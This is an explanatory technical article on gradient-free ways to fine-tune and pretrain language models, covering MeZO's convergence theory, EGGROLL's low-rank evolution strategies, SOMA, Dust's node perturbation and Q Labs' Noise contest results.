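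Malladi and colleagues nevertheless report that MeZO needed only half as many GPU-hours as Adam for OPT-30B. Adam had to split that model across eight GPUs, and each of its steps took nearly eight times as long as a MeZO step. The researchers say this depends heavily on the implementation. A model with 2.7 billion weights fits on one GPU with either method. By their timings, if each method ran as many steps on that model as on OPT-30B, MeZO would take about 34 times as long as Adam.

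MeZO can also train directly on a score that has no useful gradient, such as accuracy, but it does worse than with the usual smooth loss. When classifying questions by topic, RoBERTa-large got 68.6% of answers right after MeZO maximized accuracy and 94.3% after it minimized the smooth loss.

### Why flat directions do little harm

By the worst-case bound, MeZO should have needed billions of times as many steps as gradient descent. Malladi and colleagues attribute its success to the Hessian H. A step of −η times the estimate ĝ changes the loss by about

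−η gᵀĝ + ½η² ĝᵀHĝ

The first term lowers the loss by η|g|² on average, just as in gradient descent. The second is the damage from overshooting, and with N noise vectors ĝᵀHĝ averages

(1 + 1/N) gᵀHg + |g|² tr(H)/N

The estimate's random error enters the expression only through tr(H), the sum of the curvatures, because an error along a flat direction barely changes the loss. If the largest curvature is ℓ and the effective rank is r, then tr(H) = rℓ, and the expression is at most ℓ|g|² × (r + N + 1)/N. In the worst case, every direction curves equally, so r equals d and the factor is (d + N + 1)/N as before. With r = 30 and one vector per step, the factor is only 32. The estimate is still almost perpendicular to the gradient, but most of its length lies along directions where moving barely changes the loss.

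This guarantee for a single step requires a matrix of effective rank at most r that sets an upper limit on the curvature in every direction. Only upward curvature is limited, so the large negative eigenvalues that Granziol and Juarev found in a large language model would not violate this condition. The limit must hold within a distance of ηdG from the current weights, where G is the length of the largest gradient for any one example. For OPT-13B, that distance is around 100,000 times the length of a typical step.

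To extend the guarantee to the whole of training, Malladi and colleagues add two more assumptions:

- The gradient must not become small while the loss is still well above its minimum. Precisely, ½|g|² must be at least μ times the excess loss, where μ is a positive constant.
- The noise from using random batches must shrink in proportion to the excess loss as training progresses.

ES with N vectors then needs about r/N + 1 times as many steps as SGD, whatever d is.

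They could not test the central assumption directly, because measuring the effective rank, r, of a large model would have taken too much computation. They relied on studies of smaller networks, in which most eigenvalues lie near zero and a few stand out, and treated the number of outliers as an upper limit on r. That limit holds only if the remaining eigenvalues add up to almost nothing. If one direction had a curvature of 100 and a billion others had a curvature of 0.001, there would be one outlier, but r would be about 10,000.

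The indirect evidence is better. Malladi and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with two methods that usually train fewer than 1% as many weights: LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to some layers, and prefix tuning, which trains a few additional inputs. If the number of evaluations needed depended on the number of weights, LoRA and prefix tuning should have learned much faster with MeZO, but all three methods learned at similar speeds over the first 5,000 steps. Rescaling the noise layer by layer, which was meant to reduce the variance of the estimate, did not help either.

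The step counts are also consistent with a small effective rank, r. If the 32-fold and 100-fold differences reflected the true slowdown, r would be about 30 for OPT and 100 for RoBERTa-large. These estimates are rough because the team chose the step counts in advance and compared MeZO with Adam, whereas the theorem compares it with SGD.

Dividing a fixed number of evaluations differently made little difference. With 10,000 forward passes on RoBERTa-large, the scores on three tasks were:

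| Noise vectors per step | SST-2 | SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | TREC (topic of a question) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 89.5 | 68.6 | 62.3 |
| 16 | 90.4 | 67.0 | 62.8 |

The theory predicts this as long as N stays well below r. Matching one gradient step takes about r + N + 1 vectors in total, so a population much larger than r wastes evaluations, although it still reduces the number of sequential updates.

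### When the number of weights comes back

The guarantee is less independent of d than it looks, because the number of gradient steps that it multiplies depends on conditioning. On a quadratic loss, that number grows in proportion to κ, so ES with one vector per step needs a number of steps roughly proportional to rκ, the same product as in Morinaga and Sakuma's guarantee for a selection-based method. If every direction has a curvature of at least μ, then tr(H) is at least dμ. Dividing by the largest curvature shows that r is at least d/κ, and therefore

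rκ ≥ d

A small effective rank thus goes together with a large condition number. If training has to converge in every direction, the guaranteed number of evaluations is at least proportional to the number of weights, d. It can be independent of d only if training doesn't have to converge in most directions.

Preconditioning also helps ES less than it helps gradient descent. Equalizing the curvatures brings κ down to 1 but raises r to d. In the word-frequency example, perfect preconditioning would cut the steps gradient descent needs by a factor of about 100,000, but it would cut rκ only by a factor of 12, from 1.2 million to 100,000.

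Fine-tuning is easier for search because pretraining has already settled most directions in weight space. Malladi and colleagues build this into their theory by assuming that the model has in effect already trained on the new task for many steps. Their prompts bring the task closer to pretraining by presenting each example as text with a word for the model to fill in. Without prompts, MeZO's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 51.9% on SST-2, where guessing gives about 50%, and from 65.1% to 34.8% on SNLI, where guessing gives about 33%. Starting from random weights removes the advantage of pretraining altogether. Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining needs large populations and concluded that methods with two evaluations per step are unsuitable for it.

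### Tests and refinements since 2025

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using 30 copies and the same noise scale and learning rate for each, and all seven improved at an arithmetic puzzle. If the number of copies needed grew in proportion to the number of weights, the largest model would have needed 16 times as many as the smallest. For a model with 7 billion weights, the formula for a linear loss gives the update a cosine of about 0.00007 with the gradient. The larger models were mostly better at the puzzle to begin with, so this is not a clean test of whether size matters, but the results are consistent with the number of evaluations needed depending on effective rank.

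Newer methods target problems that the theory doesn't remove. *AdaMeZO* (2026) addresses poor conditioning by adding Adam-style rescaling to MeZO without storing Adam's running averages. On OPT-1.3B, it beat MeZO on all but one task. The paper's experiments also show that MeZO can lose accuracy relative to gradient training when data are scarce. With 16 examples per class, MeZO averaged 64.8 over six tasks on RoBERTa-large, against 73.0 for gradient training. The corresponding MeZO scores from Malladi and colleagues average about 67, and with 512 examples per class their MeZO came within 4 points of Adam on average.

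Other methods reduce the number of directions searched. Many of them write the change to a layer as the product of two thin matrices and add noise to both. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the product the same but alters the effect of the noise, so the search depends on an arbitrary choice of factors. *Zeroth-Order Riemannian Optimization on Fixed-Rank Manifolds for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoids this by searching directly over changes of a fixed rank. Wang, Wang and Zhang prove that the basic version converges even on non-convex losses. In their experiments, accuracy was competitive with other methods that use only forward passes, and memory use stayed at the level needed to run the model. LoRA did not make MeZO faster, so such methods may help more by keeping updates compact than by reducing the number of evaluations.

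### Guessing instead of measuring slopes

These formulas don't apply to blind guessing, because it does not estimate a slope. If each guess succeeds independently with probability p, the expected number of guesses until the first success is 1/p. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p guesses.

The number of weights, d, affects how many guesses are needed only through p, the probability that a random guess succeeds, but that effect can be enormous. If each weight must independently land in the better half of its range, p is 1/2^d, and a network with 1,000 weights needs about 10³⁰¹ guesses on average. The computation needed to estimate a gradient grows only in proportion to d.

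Averaging random vectors approximates the gradient's direction much better than picking the best one. In a network with a billion weights, the average of 1,000 random vectors, each weighted by the slope of the loss along it, has a cosine of about 0.001 with the gradient. Finding a single random vector that well aligned would take about 10²¹⁹ draws. Even the best of a million typically has a cosine of only 0.00015, while the weighted average of all million has a cosine of 0.03.

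Guessing is practical only when the probability p that a guess succeeds is large. Random weights for a large network almost never produce a working language model, but p could be much higher for small random changes to a model that already works, if a large share of the nearby weight settings are also good.

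## How can a large population be evaluated cheaply?

A GPU can score thousands of perturbed copies of a model almost as fast as it runs the unperturbed model on the same amount of text, if the copies share one set of weights and differ only by small corrections. EGGROLL, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, does this by building each copy's noise from two short lists of numbers per layer. Each evaluation then takes far less time than in plain ES, but training needs just as many evaluations.

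### Why separate weights waste a GPU

A GPU has to fetch a weight from memory before it can multiply by it. An algorithm's arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations it performs for each byte it moves. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but its memory supplies only 3.35 trillion bytes per second. According to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an algorithm therefore needs an arithmetic intensity of about 300 operations per byte to use the H100 fully. Below that, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

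A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and each token uses it in two operations, so a single token gives an intensity of one operation per byte. When a layer processes many tokens together, the GPU fetches each weight once and reuses it for all of them, so the intensity is roughly the number of tokens. Sarkar and colleagues also count the bytes for the layer's inputs and outputs, and calculate that a layer 8,192 wide needs 324 tokens at a time to reach an intensity of 300.

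In plain ES, every copy has its own weights. If each copy processes one token at a time, the GPU fetches a new matrix for every token and uses each number in it once. The intensity stays below 1 however large the population is, so the GPU does at most about 1/300 of the arithmetic it could. The intensity needed to use a GPU fully has also risen with each of Nvidia's last three chip designs, Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell, according to the cloud-computing company Modal.

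The problem disappears if each copy processes many tokens at once. MeZO avoids it by running a whole batch of text through one copy. Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies, and Sarkar and colleagues point out that Qiu's group had each copy write hundreds of answers and kept only a few copies on a GPU at a time. Plain ES is wasteful when the population is large and each copy handles few tokens at once. Copies handle few tokens at once when they write answers token by token, or when they are recurrent networks, which also read text one token at a time.

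### EGGROLL step by step

Sarkar and colleagues released EGGROLL in November 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The name stands for Evolution Guided General Optimisation via Low-rank Learning. For a layer W with m outputs and n inputs, one update works as follows:

1. For each copy, draw a matrix A with m rows and r columns and a matrix B with n rows and r columns, both filled with standard normal numbers. The copy's noise is E = ABᵀ/√r. Here r is the rank of the noise, not the effective rank of the Hessian. It is usually 1, in which case A and B are single lists, a and b, and the noise on the weight from input j to output i is aᵢ × bⱼ.
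2. Run the whole population as one batch. For an input x, a copy's output is (W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r) A(Bᵀx). Every copy uses the same W in the first term, so the GPU computes that term for all of them in one large matrix multiplication. The second term is the copy's own correction. At rank 1, it takes the products of matching entries of b and x, adds them up to get a single number, and multiplies a by it.
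3. Score every copy.
4. Average the noise matrices, each multiplied by its copy's score, and add the result, times the learning rate, to W. At rank 1, this is also a single matrix multiplication. Stack all the a lists in one matrix and all the b lists in another, multiply each a list by its score, and multiply the two matrices. The GPU never has to write out any copy's full noise.

For example, suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), a is (1, −1), b is (1, 2) and σ is 0.1. For the input x = (3, 1), the shared product Wx is (5, 13). The dot product of b and x is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, so the correction is 0.1 × 5 × (1, −1) = (0.5, −0.5) and the output is (5.5, 12.5). Adding the full noise matrix to W first would give the same output.

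In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, full noise takes about 16.8 million numbers per copy. At rank 1, it takes 8,192, about 2,000 times fewer. The corrections add only 0.06% to the layer's arithmetic. At an H100's peak rates, passing one token through this layer for each of 1,000 copies would take:

| Method | Data moved | Time to move it | Time for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate full noise for each copy | 33.6 GB | 10 ms | 0.034 ms |
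| Shared weights with rank-1 corrections | 0.07 GB | 0.020 ms | 0.034 ms |
| Shared weights without noise | 0.05 GB | 0.015 ms | 0.034 ms |

The GPU can move data and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the running time. Moving data takes longer than calculating when the noise is full-rank, but calculating takes longer when the noise is rank-1, as in ordinary use of the model.

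The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of pairs of lists, like a and b, needed to build it. The update can have a higher rank than any one copy's noise, because adding up N noise matrices of rank r gives a rank of up to N × r, or the layer's smaller dimension if that is less. With 4,096 copies at rank 1, an update can change a 4,096-wide layer in any direction. If the search is over a LoRA adapter's weights instead, the total change never exceeds the adapter's low rank, however many copies the search uses.

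### How much faster it runs

Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold speed-up over plain ES and up to 91% of the throughput of ordinary inference (running the model without training it). They timed a linear model of width 8,192 on one GPU equivalent to an H100, with 16-bit numbers and batches of up to 1,024. They generated the noise in advance; generating it during the run lowered throughput.

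These conditions favor EGGROLL. A linear model skips the attention and text generation that take time in a language model. The baseline also gives every input its own full noise matrix, so the gain would be much smaller over an ES that reuses each copy hundreds of times. Small networks benefit less too. In simulated games with several cooperating players and networks 64 units wide, EGGROLL trained up to 2.4 times as fast as plain ES.

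A full language-model system provides some evidence that sharing the base model saves time. *PopuLoRA* (2026) uses gradients to train a population of LoRA adapters on answers that the models write themselves. All the adapters share one pass through the base model when writing these answers. Training eight adapters took only 1.31 times as long as training one.

At 91% of inference speed, scoring a copy takes about as long as 1.1 forward passes. If backpropagation used the GPU equally well, scoring 1,000 copies on the same data would take about as long as computing 370 gradients.

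### Why Sarkar and colleagues chose recurrent models

A Transformer writing text stores a key and a value, each a list of numbers, for every earlier token in every layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This KV cache grows with the length of the text. In ordinary inference, many answers to the same question can share the question's part of the cache. Perturbed copies of the model compute different keys and values, so each needs its own cache.

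In a Transformer with 7 billion weights, 32 layers of width 4,096, and full 16-bit keys and values, each token adds about half a megabyte to the cache, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes up half a gigabyte. On a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, the weights take up 14 gigabytes, which leaves room for the caches of about 125 copies. Keeping the GPU busy takes about 300. Many recent Transformers have smaller caches because their attention heads share keys and values, but the cache still grows with every token.

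A recurrent model instead summarizes the earlier text in a state of fixed size. Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned recurrent models from the RWKV-7 family and used the memory saved on caches for more copies. With a 7-billion-weight model, they generated 1,024 answers in parallel on each GPU. GRPO, which also needs memory for gradients and the optimizer, could generate only 32. They say they also chose RWKV because a growing cache is awkward to program in JAX, the software they used, and because they already had working RWKV code.

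Recurrent networks were also attractive for pretraining with ES because ES can handle a sequence of any length without using more memory, whereas backpropagation has to store signals from every token.

Sarkar and colleagues later ran EGGROLL on transformers also, using vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. vLLM already lets many adapters share a base model. They capped each vLLM instance at 384 sequences at a time, so a larger population has to run in turns or on more GPUs.

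### Sending scores instead of gradients

A population can also be spread over many machines with very little communication. In ordinary distributed training, each worker computes a gradient on its own data, and the workers combine their gradients. For a billion weights at two bytes each, one gradient takes up 2 gigabytes. ES workers send only their scores when they share random seeds, as Salimans and colleagues had them do, because each worker can use the seeds to rebuild the noise and compute the same new weights. With 1,440 workers and four bytes per score, each worker receives less than 6 kilobytes per update, regardless of model size.

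EGGROLL can use even less. In its pretraining experiments, it adds noise to one copy of the model, subtracts the same noise from another, and records only which copy did better or whether they tied. Five results fit in one byte, since they have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations and a byte can hold 256 values. The results for a population of 1,048,576 copies therefore take about 105 kilobytes, roughly 1/19,000 the size of the gradient of a model with a billion weights.

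Reducing traffic this way adds computation, because every worker has to rebuild everyone's noise. Salimans and colleagues kept this to a small share of the running time by generating a large block of random numbers once and taking slices from it. It helped that their networks were small and that each score came from a whole episode of play. With EGGROLL at rank 1, combining the noise of N copies takes about as much arithmetic as passing N tokens through the model. If 1,000 workers split a population and scored each copy on 100 tokens, every worker would do about ten times as much arithmetic rebuilding the update as scoring its own copies.

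One worker can instead compute the update and send out the new weights, but this again moves gigabytes over the network. Sarkar and colleagues do this in their Transformer system, where fast direct links between GPUs make it practical.

*SeedFlood* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) reduces the rebuilding work for computers that communicate only with their neighbors. The computers generate the same two thin matrices, U and V, from a common seed. Each computer's noise for a layer combines one column of U with one column of V. To build the update, a computer adds the scores it has received to a small table C, which has one entry for each pairing of a U column with a V column, and then calculates UCVᵀ once. Applying thousands of messages this way was up to 2,000 times as fast as rebuilding each noise matrix separately. The search can use only these columns until the computers draw new ones, but in tests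 it was as accurate as search with unrestricted noise. On a ring of 16 computers, SeedFlood sent between 10,000 and 10 million times fewer bytes than earlier zeroth-order methods, which exchange weights between neighbors, and it scored higher on nearly all tasks.

### What low-rank noise does to the update

Each entry of rank-1 noise is the product of two normally distributed numbers, so it is more often close to zero and more often extreme than an entry of Gaussian noise. The entries are also dependent, because all the weights leading to one output share the same aᵢ. At higher rank, each entry is a sum of more such products, which brings the noise closer to Gaussian.

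Sarkar and colleagues prove that, when the scores are bounded, the gap between the average updates of EGGROLL and plain ES shrinks at least as fast as 1/r, where r is the rank. Doubling the rank roughly halves the largest possible gap. Sums of random numbers usually approach a Gaussian more slowly, in proportion to 1/√r, so halving the gap would take four times the rank. EGGROLL does better because its noise is symmetric, which cancels the slowest-shrinking part of the error. Their linearization theorem also covers rank 1, so for large enough models and small enough σ, both methods follow the ordinary gradient.

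Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, show that the average update is exactly the gradient on any quadratic loss, whatever the rank. Errors appear only when the curvature changes within the range of the noise. These errors can be serious in principle, because Kaya and Hashemi constructed a function on which rank-1 updates move away from the best setting while rank-2 updates move towards it. In small blocks of a language model with 0.6 billion weights, however, the average over 8,192 noise directions had a cosine of about 0.98 with the true gradient at every rank they tried. In fine-tuning, rank 8 gave no clear improvement over rank 1 and made each update take 12 to 25% longer.

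These results concern the average update. With a limited number of copies, the random error matters much more, and low-rank noise does not reduce it. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that for a linear loss, the expected squared error of N directions, relative to the squared length of the gradient, is

(mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r) / N

The first two terms are the d + 1 found earlier for ordinary Gaussian noise, with d = mn. The last term comes from using low-rank noise. For a 4,096-wide layer at rank 1, it adds only 0.098% to the 16.8 million from mn, so a cosine of 0.5 with that layer's gradient still takes about 5.6 million noise directions. EGGROLL describes each direction with 8,192 numbers, but the directions still vary over all 16.8 million dimensions.

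Kaya and Hashemi save evaluations by a constant factor. EGGROLL normally evaluates each direction twice, once with each sign. Their variant, LOO-ROLL, instead evaluates each direction once and subtracts the average score of the other copies. The same number of evaluations then covers twice as many directions, which halved the squared error in their tests.

Using the saved evaluations for more accurate updates made no clear difference in 13 of 14 fine-tuning settings, perhaps because the learning rate stayed the same. Using them to make additional updates helped much more. On grade-school mathematics, a model with 8 billion weights reached 80.0% accuracy with LOO-ROLL and 65.9% with EGGROLL in the same training time.

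## Can a language model be pretrained without backpropagation?

Researchers have pretrained small language models without backpropagation, but only on tiny amounts of text or with far more computation than backpropagation needs. In 2025, Sarkar and colleagues trained one by adding noise to its weights. In October 2026, Q Labs published Dust, which instead adds noise to the signals between layers and needs far fewer evaluations. Dust roughly matches backpropagation when both use plain SGD but trails it when both use Adam. Entrants in a public contest have since reached much lower losses, largely by replacing random noise with systematic measurements.

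### A million copies of an integer network

Sarkar and colleagues built EGG (Evolved Generative GRU), a network poorly suited to backpropagation, to show what EGGROLL could train without derivatives. A GRU, or gated recurrent unit, reads text in order and updates a fixed-size memory as it goes. EGG has 6 layers of width 256 and about 4.9 million weights. Every weight is an 8-bit integer between −127 and 127, and the signals between layers are also integers.

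The network has no activation functions, the nonlinear functions that designers normally put between layers. Without any nonlinearity, a stack of layers would do no more than a single matrix multiplication. In EGG, clipping results above 127 to 127 provides enough nonlinearity. The all-integer design suits the H100, whose fastest matrix operation is 8-bit integer multiplication. Developers can use backpropagation to prepare networks for 8-bit weights, but they normally keep the signals in floating-point form during training.

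EGG predicts text one character at a time. One training step works like this:

1. Draw rank-1 noise for each pair of copies, add it to one copy and subtract it from the other. The noise on a weight is typically about 1, while the weights themselves start with a typical size of 16.
2. Run both copies on the same 100 characters, starting from the memory they had at the end of the previous step.
3. Record 1 if the first copy predicted the text better, −1 if the second did, and 0 for a tie.
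4. For each weight, multiply each pair's noise by its result and add up the products. If the total is far enough from zero, move the weight one unit up or down. Otherwise leave it alone.

The threshold in the last step rises during training. Nearly all the weights move at first, but only about 6% move per step after 1,000 steps.

Sarkar and colleagues tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576 copies, with 16 text sequences per step. The best run reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte on unseen text, compared with 8 for guessing evenly among the 256 possible bytes. A Transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation with plain SGD and the same batch size, reached 3.58. A population of 2, which MeZO uses, did much worse than the large ones.

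### What the SGD baseline leaves open

The experiment shows that a large enough population can pretrain a network that has no usable gradient. It provides much less evidence about whether search can beat gradients. Plain SGD is a poor optimizer for Transformers on text, as Kunstner and colleagues' experiments with rare words showed, and no developer would choose it. The two networks also have different designs, so the 0.18-bit gap reflects architecture as well as training method.

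The largest population used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline and, by the count below, roughly 22,000 times as much arithmetic per step. At each step, about a million copies of the model process 100 characters each, about 105 million in total, to learn from 1,600 characters of text. Computing a gradient on those 1,600 characters takes as much arithmetic as a forward pass over 4,800. The ratio of GPU-hours is probably so much smaller because a batch of 16 sequences leaves most of a GPU idle during backpropagation. With 180 times the GPU-hours, a developer using backpropagation could train with bigger batches, a bigger model or more passes through the text.

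Sarkar and colleagues present the result as a sign that extra computation alone could improve models when data are limited. Their follow-up tests, which varied the number of sequences per step from 4 to 1,024, showed a limit to this. A population of N copies needed about N/4,096 sequences per step to do nearly as well as it could. A million copies would need about 256 sequences, but the main experiment used 16. With only four sequences per step, increasing the population from 262,144 to 1,048,576 quadrupled the computation but barely changed the result.

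The network's small size also helped. About a million copies in opposite pairs cover 524,288 noise directions, or about one for every nine weights. If every pair gave an exact slope on the same text, the update would have a cosine of about 0.31 with the true gradient, by the formula for a linear loss. A model with a billion weights would need about 108 million directions to reach the same cosine.

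### Weight noise at equal GPU-hours

Zeroth-order methods had proved useful in fine-tuning, but researchers had paid little attention to using them for pretraining. Allaire, Ghazvini Nejad and colleagues, in *Zeroth Order Optimization for Pretraining Language Models*, knew of no earlier study of zeroth-order pretraining. *Zeroth-order Kronecker optimization for pretraining language models* (2025) points to one way pretraining is harder. During pretraining, the information in each layer's gradient is spread across many directions, so a search confined to a few combined directions may miss part of it.

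The paper's method, KronZO, therefore builds its noise as a Kronecker product, in which every entry of one small matrix multiplies a full copy of another. Two 64-by-64 matrices, or 8,192 numbers in all, can produce full-rank noise for a 4,096-by-4,096 layer of weights. EGGROLL's rank-1 noise takes up the same space, but EGGROLL reaches full rank only by adding up many different rank-1 matrices.

*EA4LLM* (2025) also trains language models with an evolution strategy, using pairs of opposite perturbations, ranked scores and separate controls for groups of layers. It suggests that such methods could reduce the computation needed for training and open up research to groups without GPUs. Skipping the backward pass saves memory, but based on the arithmetic above, training this way would probably take more computation.

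A fairer way to compare these methods is to give each the same hardware for the same time. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) does this with models of 8.44 million weights. It starts from the error formula given earlier. If the number of perturbations has to grow in proportion to the number of weights, and each evaluation also takes proportionally longer, the computation per step grows with the square of the model's size.

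Their own method, SOMA, splits the model into separate recurrent networks, called experts, and trains each one on its own cluster of the data. They compared it with EGGROLL and with SPSA, which measures slopes from opposite pairs as MeZO does and averages them over many directions. After about 150 GPU-hours, the losses, converted here to bits per byte, were:

| Method | Test loss | Loss on WikiText-103 |
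|---|---|---|
| SOMA, two experts, 64 perturbations | 2.54 | 2.99 |
| SPSA, one model, 64 to 1,024 perturbations | 2.89–3.04 | 3.25–3.40 |
| EGGROLL, one model | 3.19 | 3.59 |

Using sixteen times as many perturbations changed SPSA's result little, because each update became more accurate but fewer of them fitted into the budget.

SOMA benefits from giving each expert its own loss. When two experts share a loss, the noise added to one changes the score the other receives, and their effects on the score can't be separated. Separate losses remove this interference. Chaubard and colleagues prove that, for N experts of equal size and a loss that separates by expert, independent losses cut the relative variance of the gradient estimate to about 1/N. In a four-expert test with the same noise and data, separate losses gave a test loss 0.05 bits per byte lower than a shared loss after 1,000 updates.

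Splitting prevents the experts from learning anything jointly. It also takes more computation as the number of experts grows. An ensemble of 256 experts reached a slightly lower loss than an ensemble of eight, but needed about 60 times as much training computation.

### Adding noise to signals instead of weights

Node perturbation extends the same idea by scoring each unit's output instead of each weight. It is decades old, and Dahal and colleagues cite work on it from 1990 and 2003.

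In a layer that computes y = Wx for a single token, each weight's slope is its input times the slope at its output. A forward pass already supplies the inputs x, so only the output slopes are missing.

Node perturbation estimates those slopes by adding noise σa to y and measuring the change in the loss. Suppose x is (3, 1), the noise vector a is (1, −1) and σ is 0.1, so the two outputs change by 0.1 and −0.1. If the loss falls by 0.02, its slope along a is −0.02/0.1 = −0.2. Multiplying a by this slope gives an estimate of (−0.2, 0.2) for the output slopes. Multiplying each output slope by each input gives the estimated gradient for the weights, with rows (−0.6, −0.2) and (0.6, 0.2). A real estimate would average the results from many noise vectors.

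The formula for random error carries over, except that the number of outputs replaces the number of weights. For one token in a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs:

| | Noise on the weights | Noise on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers per perturbation | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| Perturbations needed for a cosine of 0.5 | 5.6 million | about 1,370 |

Noise on the weights can affect this token only by changing the layer's 4,096 outputs. Most of the 16.8 million random numbers therefore cancel out or have no effect on the loss, yet the update uses all of them. Adding noise to the outputs instead avoids this waste, but it requires a formula for how the weights produce the outputs. The method uses that formula to apply one step of the chain rule, and measures how the outputs affect the loss.

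The number of tokens in a batch of text could undo the advantage. If every token gets its own noise but the search records only the total loss, the score for each token's noise also includes the effects of all the others. With T tokens of similar importance, the variance of the error is about T times what it would be if each token's noise were scored on that token's loss alone. A language model allows this per-token scoring because it predicts the next token at every position, which gives a separate loss for each one.

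### How Dust assigns credit

Dust adds independent noise at every token, so each token works like a member of a population. One forward pass over a few thousand tokens tests a few thousand noise vectors. Dahal and colleagues call this a virtual population because it doesn't require altered copies of the weights.

In a Transformer, however, attention lets each token draw on earlier ones, so noise at one position can change the predictions at many later positions. According to 机器之心's *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, Dust handles this by rewarding a token's noise for the improvement in that token's own loss plus the improvements at later tokens, with a decay factor γ that makes later tokens count for less. A small γ leaves out real effects on later text, while a large one lets in more interference from other tokens' noise.

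Dust scores the noise differently in different parts of the network:

| Part of the Transformer | How Dust scores its noise |
|---|---|
| Most linear layers | Loss improvement at the same token and, with decay, at later ones |
| Query, key, value and gate layers, which control what attention passes on | Change in the attention output, compared with the error signal already estimated there |
| Output layer, which scores every possible next token | Noise added to the stored scores, with only the loss recomputed |

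The output layer needs very little computation per sample, so its population can be large. *逆伝播なしでTransformerを学習する「Dust」は何を変えるのか* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the paper, adds that a few parameters that mix the skip connections still get ordinary weight noise.

Dust's rule for attention is close to backpropagation. Once Dust has estimated a direction in which moving the attention output raises the loss, it adds noise to the queries, measures how far the output moves in that direction, and uses that measurement to score the noise. Backpropagation also passes an error signal from the output of attention to its inputs, but it uses derivatives instead of measured changes.

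Dust limits interference further by perturbing different types of layer separately, and it stores the unperturbed results to avoid recomputing them. Q Labs also tuned three settings for different layers: the noise strength, the share of samples and the range of tokens that receive credit. Dust produces an estimated gradient and passes it to an ordinary optimizer such as SGD or Adam.

### How well Dust trains

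Dahal and colleagues trained Transformers with 2 million to 243 million weights on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, using at most 20 million tokens. With large populations and SGD, Dust came close to backpropagation and beat it in several settings. 机器之心 notes that some of these wins were projected from fitted curves rather than measured in training runs.

Backpropagation with Adam, however, reached a lower loss than Dust with AdamW. Q Labs' *Noise* (2026), the page for the contest described below, reports losses of 3.769 for backpropagation and 4.167 for Dust, using a model with 37.7 million weights after one pass through 10 million tokens. A loss of 3.769 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 43 equally likely tokens, and 4.167 to choosing among about 65.

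Random error is a likely cause of the gap, because it can swamp the small gradients that Adam would otherwise enlarge. If so, Dust matches backpropagation under SGD partly because SGD makes poor use of an exact gradient.

With 64 samples, Dust reached a lower loss than a Transformer version of EGGROLL, which adds noise to the weights, did with a population of 16,384, or 256 times as many samples. Dahal and colleagues estimate that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient overall when training on a million tokens or more. They extrapolated the larger figure, because no one has run EGGROLL with a population large enough to match Dust. The estimate is still plausible. By the formula above, adding noise to the outputs of a layer with 1,000 inputs, rather than to its weights, cuts the squared error to about a thousandth, and scoring tokens separately reduces it further.

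Larger models did not need larger populations. The model with 243 million weights beat one 120 times smaller at most population sizes, and the larger models gained more from additional samples. This contradicts the simple rule that error grows with the number of weights, but it fits the theory of effective rank, in which errors along flat directions barely affect the loss. Any training method would probably show some of this advantage, since larger models usually reach a lower loss on the same text. A cleaner test would compare how far Dust falls short of backpropagation at each model size.

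Dahal and colleagues also compared Dust's estimated gradients with exact ones. The match improved as the population grew, and it held up at every scale they tested, up to 1 billion tokens. These measurements show that Dust can still estimate a gradient late in training. They don't show that a model trained with Dust would reach that point, since the longest Dust training run used only 20 million tokens.

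### Is it really pretraining?

These results are limited because the models received very little pretraining and the comparisons with backpropagation matched the amount of text but not the amount of computation.

Ten million tokens for 37.7 million weights is about one token for every four weights, while developers usually train on at least 20 tokens per weight. Early in training, a model mostly learns which words are common and which tend to follow one another. A method could handle that stage well and still fail later, when the remaining improvements are small and the gradient is harder to separate from noise. The gradient comparison at up to 1 billion tokens is some evidence against this worry.

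The unequal computation matters more for the claim that Dust competes with backpropagation. Comparing the methods after one pass through the same text ignores Dust's extra computation and prevents backpropagation from making more passes, the obvious way to use the same amount. Q Labs would answer that text is becoming scarcer than computing power. That is a fair reason to hold the text fixed but not to allow only one pass, and Q Labs' own Slowrun contest allows gradient methods unlimited passes.

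According to 机器之心, an independent replication by SOTAAZ Lab largely reproduced the SGD results for one pass through the data, but found only a small difference between Dust and backpropagation and no clear advantage for Dust. When the lab gave backpropagation a better optimizer or let it make several passes, backpropagation was clearly ahead and took far less computation.

Dahal and colleagues say that Dust still takes far more computation than backpropagation and would have to reduce it by several orders of magnitude to compete. They do not offer it as a practical replacement today.

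### From 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds

Q Labs launched the Noise contest in October 2026 to speed up that process. Every entrant trains the same 37.7-million-weight Transformer for at most one pass over the same 10 million tokens of FineWeb. The rules forbid backpropagation, including automatic differentiation and handwritten backward passes. Entrants may choose the starting weights, the batch size and how they use their forward passes. One track rewards the lowest validation loss, and the other rewards the shortest time to reach a loss of 4.2.

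Dust with AdamW set the first record on both tracks, with a loss of 4.167 after 1.76 hours. Within ten days, entrants had cut the time to 1.6 seconds, a speed-up of about 4,000 times. The lowest loss fell too:

| Training method | Validation loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dust with AdamW | 4.167 | 65 |
| Backpropagation with Adam | 3.769 | 43 |
| Best contest entry | 3.676 | 39 |

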